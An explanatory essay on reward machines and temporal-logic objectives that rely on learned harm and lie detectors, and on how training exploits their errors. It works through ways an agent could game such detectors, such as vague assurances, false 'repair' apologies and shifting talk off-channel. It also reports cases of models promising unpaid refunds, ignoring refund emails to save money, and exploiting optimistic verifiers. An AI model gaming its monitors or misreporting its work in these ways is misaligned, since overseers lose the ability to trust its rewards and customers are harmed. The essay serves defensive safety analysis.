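# Learned harm and deception detectors in reward machines and temporal-logic objectives, and what optimization does to them

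## Reward machines, temporal logic and learned propositions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the rewards. Two formal languages suit tasks that take many steps and involve both things to achieve and things to avoid. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences of steps. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that outputs rewards as events occur. Both build on atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a single step, such as "the agent is at the office".

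In a simulator, a programmer can usually compute such facts exactly. No code can do the same for whether harm occurred or the agent lied, so a specification that includes these propositions has to get their truth values from a learned detector. An agent trained on the specification is then also trained on the detector's mistakes. No known study combines a full temporal specification with learned propositions for harm or deception, so the evidence has to come from related settings.

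### Steps, labels and traces

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′|s, a) for each next state, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

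A labelling function translates this into propositions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as L: S × A × S → 2^P, where P is the set of propositions and 2^P is the set of all its subsets. Given a state, an action and the next state, L returns the set of propositions that hold at that step. Applying L to every step of an episode gives a trace, which is a sequence σ₁, σ₂, … of these sets. Some definitions label only states, but labelling transitions fits lying better because a lie is something the agent does rather than a state of the world.

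Suppose an agent handles customer refunds for a shop. At each step it sees the customer's messages and the order record, then sends a reply, issues a payment or closes the case. The example uses three propositions: *done* (the case closes at this step), *harm* (the step harms the customer) and *lie* (the step contains a lie). An honest episode might have the trace ∅, ∅, {done}. If the agent lies about the refund deadline and then closes the case, the trace is {lie}, {done}.

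LTL adds time. The grammar that Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, set out has the ordinary connectives plus two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). The formula φ U ψ holds when ψ becomes true at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Two more operators follow from U. "Eventually", F φ, abbreviates true U φ. "Always", G φ, abbreviates ¬F¬φ: there is no step at which φ fails. The refund agent's specification is then

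G(¬harm ∧ ¬lie) ∧ F done

or in words: never harm, never lie, and at some point close the case.

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, so the formula would constrain the agent forever, even after the case had closed. But a refund episode ends at *done*. Over traces that end there, the formula is equivalent to (¬harm ∧ ¬lie) U (done ∧ ¬harm ∧ ¬lie), which requires *harm* and *lie* to be false at every step, including the last. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward machines can express everything that LTL over finite traces can.

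### The refund machine

Formally, a simple reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, T, δ_u, δ_r⟩. U is a finite set of machine states (no relation to the "until" operator), u₀ is the starting state and T is a set of terminal states. The transition function δ_u takes the current machine state and the current set of true propositions and gives the next machine state. The reward function δ_r takes the same two inputs and gives a number. The refund machine has one working state, one success state and one failure state:

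| Machine state | What holds at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | harm ∨ lie | failure (end) | 0 |
| working | done ∧ ¬harm ∧ ¬lie | success (end) | 1 |
| working | ¬done ∧ ¬harm ∧ ¬lie | working | 0 |

It closely resembles the example Toro Icarte and colleagues use to introduce reward machines. Their agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The agent receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, but if it breaks a decoration, the episode ends with no reward.

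A reward machine's states record past events that the environment's state may not. In the trace {lie}, {done}, for example, the last step may look exactly like the last step of an honest episode. If the environment's state doesn't record the earlier lie, the same transition should get a reward of 0 in one episode and 1 in the other, so the reward is not Markovian. Pairing each environment state s with the current machine state u fixes this. Under action a, the pair ⟨s, u⟩ moves to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with probability p(s′|s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward, δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′)), depends only on the current pair, the action and the next state, so it is Markovian over S × U. Any policy has the same expected return in this enlarged process as in the original task, and ordinary learning algorithms apply.

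The refund machine needs very little memory because it only tracks whether a lie has been recorded. If the shop forgave any lie that the agent corrected before closing, the machine would need a second working state, "lie outstanding". No reward machine can count without limit, so none can express "more honest replies than lies, over an episode of any length".

The labelling function must preserve enough of the history to determine reward and termination, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states explicitly. If *lie* is missing from σ₁, the reward is computed as if no lie had occurred.

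### Why harm and lying need a detector

Labels other than harm can be uncertain too. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car at an intersection that has to judge from cameras and LiDAR, sometimes with an obstructed view, whether a pedestrian is crossing. A better sensor would help in that case, but even a perfect transcript may not settle whether someone lied.

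The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person, while believing it false, with the intention that the other person believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is in the cemetery, though he thinks the comrade is hiding somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has not lied.

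Software produces cases like this too. Anthropic once had an older version of its model Claude run a vending machine in its office. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model promised refunds that it never processed and told customers that it would meet them in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model that confused may well have "believed" that the refunds would go out, or it may not have. The messages and the ledger show that it promised refunds and didn't pay them, but that isn't enough to determine whether *lie* is true.

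The proposition *deceive* differs from *lie* because it also depends on what the listener believes. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent deceives a target about some proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief about the proposition, and the agent does not believe the proposition. A lie that the customer sees through is therefore not deception. However, an agent that has already rejected a customer's claim can deceive them with the true reply "refunds can take thirty days", if it leads them to believe a refund is coming. G ¬lie permits that reply, so the choice between *lie* and *deceive* changes what the agent may do.

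Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think labelling is the main bottleneck for research on detecting deception. They mean strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to get some outcome. Labelling it requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They argue that for today's language models such claims are hard to establish at best, and that at worst there may be no fact about which beliefs and goals the model has. One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. It is probably carrying out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. To find out, one would have to vary what the model is told about its listener and see whether its behaviour changed, which can't be done from a trace because it records only the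 one episode that took place.

Smith and colleagues accept that ordinary post-training can reduce non-strategic deceptive behaviour, such as flattery, without anyone deciding whether the model meant to deceive. The shop could likewise drop the proposition *lie* and forbid any statement about a refund that disagrees with the ledger, which is much easier to check. This rule also penalizes honest mistakes and allows every true but misleading statement, so it is a different specification, though perhaps good enough for a shop.

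Harm raises another difficulty, since it depends on something that did not happen. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms none. Their measure of the harm from action a, in context x with outcome y, is

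h(a, x, y) = E[ max{0, W(ā, x, Y_ā) − W(a, x, y)} | a, x, y ]

where W is the person's utility, ā is a default action and Y_ā is the outcome that the default would have produced. Nobody observes Y_ā in a case where the agent did something else. Outcome data alone therefore cannot determine the expectation, and computing it takes a causal model.

Measuring harm also requires choosing a default. Suppose the refund agent turns down a valid $40 claim. The refusal does $40 of harm if the default is to pay valid claims, but none if the default is never to reply. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) builds a default utility into the causal model, so the default must still be chosen as part of the model.

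A recent simulation resembles the refund example. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing vending businesses, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. Ignoring an email is not a statement, so *lie* stays false throughout under the traditional definition. Whether *harm* holds depends on the baseline and on how many of the claims were valid, so it can't be determined from the refund totals.

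### Three kinds of detector

A detector estimates the missing fact from the available evidence and writes true or false into the trace. The simplest kind is an output classifier, which developers train on labelled examples to score the agent's reply, perhaps together with the order record.

A probe is also a small classifier, but its input is the language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing its output. Probes are appealing for lie detection because, if the network somewhere represents the fact that no refund has gone out, a probe might pick that up even when the reply sounds sincere. Some researchers argue that only such methods could catch a capable schemer, whose behaviour would be very hard to tell from an honest model's. But a probe still needs labelled examples of lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them for strategic deception.

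A developer can also use a language model as a judge by writing the criterion into a prompt ("does this reply contain a statement that the agent had reason to think false?") and taking the model's answer as the label. A judge can run without labelled examples, but checking how well it works still requires them. In a related method, the developer asks the agent itself follow-up questions, such as "did you just lie?".

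A detector can report a proposition that does not hold (a false positive) or fail to report one that does (a false negative). Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases it detects on a stated set of examples. Many detectors return a score, so someone has to set a threshold that converts it to true or false. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but a lower TPR.

### The surrogate objective

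Write L* for the true labelling function and L̂ for the one that the detectors supply. The notation follows Li and colleagues, whose *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* system fits L̂ to a fixed set of labelled episodes and then trains agents on it. The machine stays as it was. Only the labels change, and the specification as scored by L̂ is the surrogate objective. With γ = 1, both objectives for the refund agent are simply probabilities:

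- J(π) is the probability that, under policy π, the case closes with no harm and no lie according to L*.
- Ĵ(π) is the probability that it closes with no harm and no lie according to L̂.

The shop wants J to be high, but training raises Ĵ, which rewards an undetected lie as much as an honest reply. Nothing in the learning process would reveal that Ĵ has replaced J. As long as L̂ uses only the current step, the surrogate reward is Markovian over S × U, like the true reward, and the same algorithms work on it.

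This assumes that L* exists. That is unproblematic for "the robot is at a red object". For *harm*, it is true only after someone has fixed a baseline, and for *lie*, the earlier worry about underdetermined beliefs applies. If there is no fact about whether a label is correct, L̂ cannot be accurate on it.

If L* exists, the central question is about accuracy. Developers measure a detector's accuracy on a fixed set of examples, but during training the policy chooses the examples. Suppose a lie detector catches 950 of 1,000 test lies, a TPR of 95%, and the 50 misses share a style, such as vague assurances like "your refund is moving through our system". If an agent lies only in that style, the detector's TPR on its lies will be near zero, even though the TPR on the test set is still 95%. A frozen detector, which stays fixed while the policy trains, keeps this weakness throughout training. Developers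 can instead use an updated detector, which they refit as the policy changes, so that the agent has to evade a detector that is also changing.

Whether training finds the gap depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how far training or selection moves a policy towards whatever scores highest. Training for more steps usually adds pressure, and so does sampling many replies and keeping the one with the highest score.

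A common measure of how far training has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀: KL(π‖π₀) = E[ln(π(x)/π₀(x))], averaged over outputs x of the trained policy and measured in nats. If training leaves only replies of a kind that the starting policy produced one time in a thousand, in their original proportions, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. KL doesn't measure the direction of the change, so of two policies at 6.9 nats, one may have become more honest and the other better at giving vague assurances.

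The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when optimizing a measure weakens or reverses its link to what it stands for. In the refund case, Ĵ keeps rising while J rises more slowly, stalls or falls. Nobody can observe L* directly, so experimenters usually look for the effect by comparing the training detector's score with the score of a stronger evaluator held out of training. The difference is the proxy–reference gap. If the stronger evaluator misses the same lies as the detector, the measured gap is too small.

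## Which detector errors a specification rewards

Some detector errors, such as missing a lie, raise Ĵ, while others, such as falsely reporting one, lower it. Anyone can work out from the specification, before training starts, which errors could benefit an agent.

### Positive and negative propositions

The first step is to rewrite the formula in negation normal form, where negation applies only to atomic propositions. For example, ¬F lie becomes G ¬lie, ¬(a ∧ b) becomes ¬a ∨ ¬b, and a → b becomes ¬a ∨ b. A proposition occurs negatively where a negation sign precedes it and positively elsewhere. In the refund specification, G(¬harm ∧ ¬lie) ∧ F done, the proposition *done* occurs positively, and *harm* and *lie* occur negatively.

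The remaining operators (∧, ∨, X, F, G, U and the dual of U) are all monotone. Making an operand true at more steps can change the formula from false to true, but never from true to false. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the same property to analyse hardware specifications. Its standard example, "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", becomes harder to satisfy when there are more requests and easier when there are more acknowledgments.

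When the agent's behaviour is fixed and only the labels change, a false positive on a positive proposition or a false negative on a negative proposition can turn a failed episode into a successful one, but never the reverse. So if an episode violates the specification under L* but satisfies it under L̂, the reported trace must contain at least one of these errors.

| Formula | Proposition | Error that can earn undeserved reward | Error that can cost deserved reward |
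|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬lie | lie | missed lie | false report of a lie |
| F done | done | false report of completion | missed completion |
| G(harm → F repair) | harm | missed harm | false report of harm |
| G(harm → F repair) | repair | false report of repair | missed repair |

The last column matters for training too. Suppose the detector often flags the honest sentence "we can't refund this because the return window has closed" as a lie. The agent then gets more reward by leaving it out, and customers no longer learn why the shop refused the refund.

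A proposition can also occur both positively and negatively in the same formula. For example, F promise ∧ G(promise → F paid) requires the agent to promise a refund at some point and payment to follow every promise. If the agent pays without having promised anything, a false report of a promise before the payment makes the episode satisfy the formula. If it promises a second refund after paying the first, and never pays the second, failing to detect the second promise has the same effect. Both kinds of error on *promise* can therefore be rewarded. Gurfinkel and Chechik give a similar example of a formula that is not monotone in p, in which p must lead to a later step where p and q both hold. They also show that deciding monotonicity in general is as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. Checking the signs takes much less computation, and if a proposition has only one sign, the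 formula is certainly monotone in it.

The refund machine gives a reward of 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it doesn't, so these results apply to it directly. A machine with several sizes of reward may not correspond to any single formula. In that case, the developer has to compare the immediate and later rewards that follow the true label with those that follow the wrong one.

### Missed harm and false repair

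A shop might find G ¬harm too strict, since agents can correct some of their mistakes. It could instead require G(harm → F repair), where *repair* holds at a step that remedies the earlier harm. In negation normal form, this is G(¬harm ∨ F repair).

Suppose the agent wrongly rejects a $40 claim, then apologizes, then closes the case. The true trace is {harm}, ∅, {done}, which violates the formula because nobody paid the $40. If the harm detector misses the rejection, the reported trace is ∅, ∅, {done}, and the formula holds because no duty to repair arises. If the harm detector works but the repair detector mistakes the apology for a repair, the reported trace is {harm}, {repair}, {done}, and the formula also holds.

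An agent that harms the customer five times and repairs nothing can satisfy the specification if the detector misses all five harms. A single false *repair* after the fifth harm also suffices, because it makes "eventually repair" true at all five steps. If the agent found a paragraph of apology that the detector mistakes for a repair, it could add that paragraph to the end of every case. The shop can limit this by asking for a separate repair for each harm, up to some fixed number, but this requires a larger machine and a detector that matches repairs to harms.

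When no harm appears in the trace, the formula holds vacuously, whether or not a repair occurs. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. The researchers reported that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Vacuity is easy to test for in a log of refund cases by replacing F repair with "false" and checking whether the verdict changes.

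A vacuous pass is less informative here than in hardware verification, because an agent produces one both when it never harms anyone, as the shop hopes, and when the detector misses every harm it causes.

### Errors the machine cannot undo

A detector error at a single step may put the reward machine in a state that lasts for the rest of the episode. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies monitors that check a running system against a temporal specification over an unreliable channel. It calls a finite trace a good prefix if every continuation satisfies the specification, and a bad prefix if every continuation violates it. Any trace that contains p is a good prefix for F p, and any trace that contains *lie* is a bad prefix for G ¬lie.

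In the refund example, *done* means that the case closes, which ordinary code can check. Suppose the shop redefines it as "the customer's problem is solved" and has a language-model judge decide when that is true. One false positive then moves the machine to its success state, which is terminal, so the reward can't be revoked if later evidence shows the mistake. If γ is below 1, a false *done* at step 2 yields more discounted reward than a real one at step 12.

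A false positive on *lie* permanently puts the machine in its failure state even though the agent was honest, while a false negative leaves it in its working state, where the detector may still catch the next lie. A dishonest agent therefore needs the detector to miss every lie to satisfy G ¬lie, but needs only one false positive on *done* in the whole episode to satisfy F done.

Li and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on noisy reward machines that when software tracks the machine state by treating each label as correct, one wrong state carries over into every later prediction. Physical systems often have more time to recover from a wrong label. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, model a car that must stop beside a pavement if a pedestrian is there. The car can change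 its speed by only one unit per step, and its classifier runs again at every step. A slow car that mistakes the pedestrian for an empty pavement has time to correct itself, so in their results the chance of stopping correctly is generally higher at lower starting speeds. Later labels cannot correct an error that has already put a reward machine in a terminal state.

Small error rates add up quickly under these conditions. The following sums are illustrations for the refund example and come from no published study. Assume that the harm and lie detectors each have a 1% chance of a false positive at every step, and that all errors are independent. An honest, harmless agent that needs 20 steps faces 40 chances of a false alarm, so it reaches the end without one with probability

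0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A third of perfectly good episodes earn nothing. For 95% of them to survive, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.13% per check. Now give the *done* judge a 1% false positive rate as well, and consider an agent that works for 100 steps without solving anything. The probability of at least one false *done* is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Badithela and colleagues show how to do this sort of calculation for any LTL formula. They build a Markov chain from the controller's rules and the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it reports each class for each true class. A standard model checker then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. The method assumes that error rates stay fixed and that the errors at each step are independent of earlier ones, but neither assumption is safe for a detector that scores an agent in training.

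### When the same error comes back

A frozen classifier is usually deterministic, so it returns the same label every time it is given the same reply and order record. A false positive rate of 1% then means that the classifier always mislabels the same 1% of inputs.

If an agent sends the same useless reply to a deterministic classifier 100 times, it gets 100 identical labels, so its chance of a false *done* stays at 1% instead of rising to 63%, as it would if the errors were independent. However, once training has found an input that the classifier wrongly accepts, the agent can produce it in every episode and get a false *done* every time. A judge that samples its answers at random makes some random errors, which an agent can exploit by asking again, and some systematic ones, which it can exploit by reusing an input that worked.

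The difference also affects honest agents. An agent whose usual closing sentence happens to trigger the lie detector fails every episode until it learns to word the sentence differently, while an agent whose closing sentence doesn't trigger it never fails for that reason. The false-positive rate averaged over many agents may still be 1%.

This comparison of three agents uses the same assumed numbers and a lie detector with a true positive rate of 95%. Each agent takes 20 steps and then closes the case.

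- The honest agent succeeds with probability 0.67, as before.
- An agent that tells one ordinary lie needs the detector to miss it and no false alarm on the other 39 checks. Its chance is 0.05 × 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.03.
- An agent that sends only vague assurances, of a kind that neither detector ever reports, succeeds every time.

Lying is a very poor strategy when the detector's errors are independent, but it can do better than honesty when the detector has a systematic blind spot. This is because a dishonest agent in the blind spot also avoids the false alarms that make the honest agent lose a third of its episodes.

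A detector can have blind spots even on ordinary inputs. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simulated car that must not run a red light and has only a forward-facing camera. Its software gives each proposition the more probable value. If the light is green more often than red, the software records that the car did not run a red light whenever it reverses through the junction. The car therefore has an incentive to drive through backwards and ignore the light. A refund agent could similarly move the awkward part of a conversation to a phone call if the detector reads only the chat.

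### Combining detectors

An obvious defence is to use two detectors. Suppose each misses 10% of lies, and the machine records a lie if either one reports it. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss 1% of lies (10% × 10%). Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Two classifiers trained on the same examples, or two judges built on the same language model, may well miss many of the same lies.

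Even if only 1% of lies get past both detectors, a policy can learn to tell those lies. If each detector misses 100 of 1,000 test lies and both miss the same 10, a policy that tells only lies like those 10 evades both detectors every time. Adding the second detector makes such lies rarer and probably harder to find, but how far a policy can move towards them depends on optimization and can't be determined by logic. It also makes them harder to study, since a test set of 1,000 lies contains only ten examples.

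How a reward machine should combine two detectors depends on whether the proposition they detect raises or lowers the reward. The machine should accept a report of *lie* or *harm* from either detector, but require both to agree on *done* or *repair*. An undeserved reward then requires both detectors to be wrong at once. If each detector has a 1% false-positive rate per step for *done*, and their errors are independent, requiring agreement reduces the chance of a false success over 100 steps from 63% to about 1%.

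Both rules increase errors against honest agents. Doubling the *lie* and *harm* detectors raises the number of checks in 20 steps to 80, which lowers the honest agent's chance of finishing without a false alarm from 0.67 to 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45. If each *done* judge misses 10% of real completions, the pair misses 19%.

Two channels together can sometimes provide certainty that neither provides alone. Ferguson and colleagues consider one channel that may swap two neighbouring readings and another that may corrupt one reading. If both show the same run of mutually exclusive readings, then, roughly speaking, all but the last are correct. The proof relies on the channels failing in different ways and on each failing at most once. The need for different kinds of failure is a good reason to pair a language-model judge with a plain check of the payment ledger instead of a second judge. Learned detectors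 don't meet the other condition, because there is no fixed limit on how many errors they can make.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest adjustment is to move a detector's threshold. Badithela and colleagues tested this on their car, which had to stop for a pedestrian and keep going if there was none. Settings that caught more pedestrians made the car more likely to meet the first requirement and less likely to meet the second, so they concluded that no single measure of accuracy could serve every requirement. With a lower threshold on *lie*, the refund agent is rewarded for fewer lies but punished for more honest statements. With a lower threshold on *done*, the detector misses fewer completions but registers more false successes.

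Another option is to require repeated detections, and Ferguson and colleagues prove exactly what these guarantee. If noise may have altered at most *l* steps of the record, an event seen *k* + *l* times must have happened at least *k* times. Two detections of *done* are therefore enough to establish that it happened if at most one step is wrong. An event seen fewer than *k* times is only guaranteed to have happened fewer than *k* + *l* times, so a record that shows no lies, but may be wrong at one step, is compatible with one lie. Under this kind of noise, an observer can sometimes be certain that F done holds, but never that G ¬lie does.

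If a judge wrongly reports *done* with 1% probability at each step, independently, requiring two detections in a row cuts the chance of a false success over 100 steps from 63% to about 1%. It also increases false negatives, because a judge that detects a real completion 90% of the time detects it twice in a row only 81% of the time. The proposition must also stay true long enough to be checked twice, so the rule would work for "the refund is in the customer's account" but not for "the case closes at this step". The rule helps little if the judge is deterministic, because the agent can repeat the reply that caused the first false detection.

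The same rule protects honest agents when applied to *lie*. If the machine goes to failure only after two reports, the honest agent's chance of surviving 40 checks rises from 0.67 to about 0.94. But every agent can now lie once per case without sending the machine to failure, even when the detector catches the lie.

A developer can also delay the irreversible transition. A report of *done* would move the machine to a "pending" state, and the reward would follow only after a staff check or a day without complaint. This helps if the later evidence is independent of the first report, but it may not be, since a customer who has given up doesn't complain either. The delay also postpones the reward for genuine successes, and discounting reduces it. On the failure side, a "lie reported" state would let staff clear an honest agent before the episode ended. But if the agent could leave that state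 by issuing a correction, the specification would become G(lie → F correction), which has the same form as the repair formula. A false report of a correction would then earn undeserved reward too.

The last remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* illustrates the appeal with a grid of 108 squares, 2 of which contain coffee machines. A sensor detects 99% of the coffee machines and gives a false detection on 1% of the other squares. By Bayes' rule, a detection means that a coffee machine is there with a probability of only 0.65, because coffee machines are so rare that about a third of detections are false. If lies were equally rare and the lie detector equally accurate, a reward machine that moved to its failure state at the first report would be wrong about one time in three.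 A second, independent report would raise the probability to 0.995, but a second report from the same deterministic detector on the same reply should leave it at 0.65.

Software that wrongly treats repeated answers as independent becomes overconfident, and an agent can exploit this. In Li and colleagues' Gold Mining task, one did so by digging repeatedly in the same square. Their 2022 paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that waits outside a kitchen, where there is a one-in-three chance that the dishes were clean from the start. After *t* steps of waiting, treating the steps as independent gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that the dishes have been clean at some point, which is 0.98 after ten steps, although the true probability is still one in three.

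The 2024 paper recommends training a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history, so that it can learn which errors occur together. It proves that in partially observed environments this approach can in principle give the correct probabilities, while trusting each label or updating on each one independently cannot in general, even with an ideal label model. But the trained model works for only one machine, and it needs training examples with the true machine state. For a refund agent, that means knowing which past replies were lies.

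Li and colleagues also assume that the true rewards are available during training, so the agent uses the estimated probabilities only to decide what to do. The refund case is different if the shop has no true rewards and bases the reward on the estimate, because the agent then gains from anything that raises the estimated probability of success.

The estimate also depends on how common the event was and how well the sensor detected it when someone measured those rates. With the coffee sensor's numbers, the probability that the event occurred when the sensor is silent is about 0.0002. If an agent learns to lie only in a style that the detector misses, the detector is silent after every lie, and the estimated probability that the agent lied stays at about 0.0002 each time unless someone measures the rates again.

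## How far optimization can outrun a detector's tested accuracy

A detector's test results can become misleading once training changes the agent's behaviour. How misleading they can become depends on how often the starting policy already commits violations that the detector misses, and on how far training moves the policy.

### Undetected violations among the successes

The episodes that earn the refund machine's reward are either real successes or undetected violations, in which the agent harmed or lied to the customer and the detectors missed it. Write g for the probability of a real success that earns the reward, q for the probability of an undetected violation, and f for the probability of a real success that a false alarm turns into a failure. Then

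Ĵ = g + q and J = g + f,

so the surrogate overstates the true success rate by q − f.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) starts from the same split. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker gives a language model's answer a 1 or a 0. The paper assumes f = 0, which isn't true of a lie detector with false alarms, but its results are otherwise the closest existing theory to the refund case.

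Let p be the rate of undetected violations under the starting policy π₀, which ordinary tests can estimate. If π₀ commits a violation in 2% of episodes and the detectors catch 95% of those episodes, then p = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

### A ceiling from the KL divergence

Take the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies over whole episodes, and sort all possible episodes into two groups: undetected violations and everything else. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes into groups can never increase the divergence between two distributions. After the merging, only two probabilities remain for each policy, q and 1 − q after training and p and 1 − p before it. So if the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most κ,

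kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ.

For p = 0.1% and q = 80%, the first term is 0.8 × ln 800 ≈ 5.35 and the second is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.999) ≈ −0.32, so their sum is 5.03 nats. A limit of 5 nats therefore allows undetected violations in almost 80% of episodes. The table gives the highest q that the inequality allows for other values.

| Rate before training (p) | κ = 0.1 nats | κ = 1 nat | κ = 5 nats |
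|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 16% | 62% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 10% | 41% |

Better detectors lower this ceiling surprisingly little. Raising the true positive rate from 95% to 99.5% cuts p from 0.1% to 0.01%, but at 5 nats the ceiling drops only from 80% to 62%.

The actual rate of undetected violations may be below the ceiling, since KL doesn't measure the direction of the change. Multiplying the probability of every undetected violation by q/p and that of every other episode by (1 − q)/(1 − p) always gives a distribution that reaches the ceiling. If an episode is a single reply, the agent can adopt that distribution as its policy. In a longer conversation it controls only its own turns, so it may be unable to get near the ceiling if, for example, a certain lie escapes detection only when the customer asks no follow-up question.

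The κ in the inequality is the total divergence over the episode. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so κ is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. If a refund agent's policy diverges by 0.25 nats at each of 20 steps, κ is 5 nats.

### Choosing the best of many samples

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for its KL divergence from the starting policy. With n = 1,000 that is about 5.9 nats. If p = 0.1%, the chance that the 1,000 samples include at least one undetected violation is

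1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A developer who picks the best of 1,000 samples can be much more likely to end up with a violation if the detectors return a graded score instead of a yes or no. Suppose that under the starting policy 50% of episodes are real successes, 0.1% are undetected violations, and the detectors correctly reject the other 49.9%. With yes-or-no detectors, about 500 of the 1,000 samples tie for first place, and a random choice among them is a violation with probability 0.001/0.501, or 0.2%. (With so many ties, the formula overstates the divergence, which is about 0.69 nats.) But if the developer ranks the samples by a graded honesty score and the undetected violations score highest, the chosen sample is a violation 63% of the time.

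A yes-or-no label gives much less protection when honest success is rare. If the shop's records are wrong and no truthful reply can close the case, best-of-1,000 sampling still earns the reward 63% of the time, and every rewarded episode is a violation.

### When a surrogate is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that an imperfect detector is rarely good enough to guarantee that raising Ĵ never lowers J. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same condition applies when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the surrogate are considered.

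The theorem assumes a finite Markov decision process with Markovian rewards. A reward machine satisfies this once the state includes the machine state. Comparing J with Ĵ requires the states of two machines, because after an undetected lie the machine that reads L* is in its failure state while the one that reads L̂ is still working. Both rewards are Markovian over S × U × U. The agent can't observe the state of the machine that reads L*, which could be a problem, but for agents that remember the conversation, Skalse and colleagues have a simpler argument that doesn't use that state.

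Suppose J and Ĵ never disagree about which of two policies is better. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. An agent could mix these two by following the best policy with probability λ in each episode and the worst otherwise. Any policy has the same J as the mixture with λ = α for some α, and the same Ĵ as the mixture with λ = β for some β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than that policy on one objective and lower on the other. So α = β for every policy, which means that Ĵ = a + bJ for some constants a and b, with b > 0.

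Purely random errors can satisfy this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a checker that passes a fixed share ρ₀ of wrong answers and fails a fixed share ρ₁ of right ones. Then Ĵ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)J, so Ĵ and J rise together as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1. If the rates are known, subtracting ρ₀ from each reward and dividing the result by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ makes the reward correct on average.

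*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this distinction directly. Its experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven deliberately damaged checkers while an exact checker scored every sampled output. Noise weakened the training signal. Training against one of the optimistic checkers lowered the model's true reward in every replication run, significantly in most, and the model exploited a second optimistic checker, built differently, even more.

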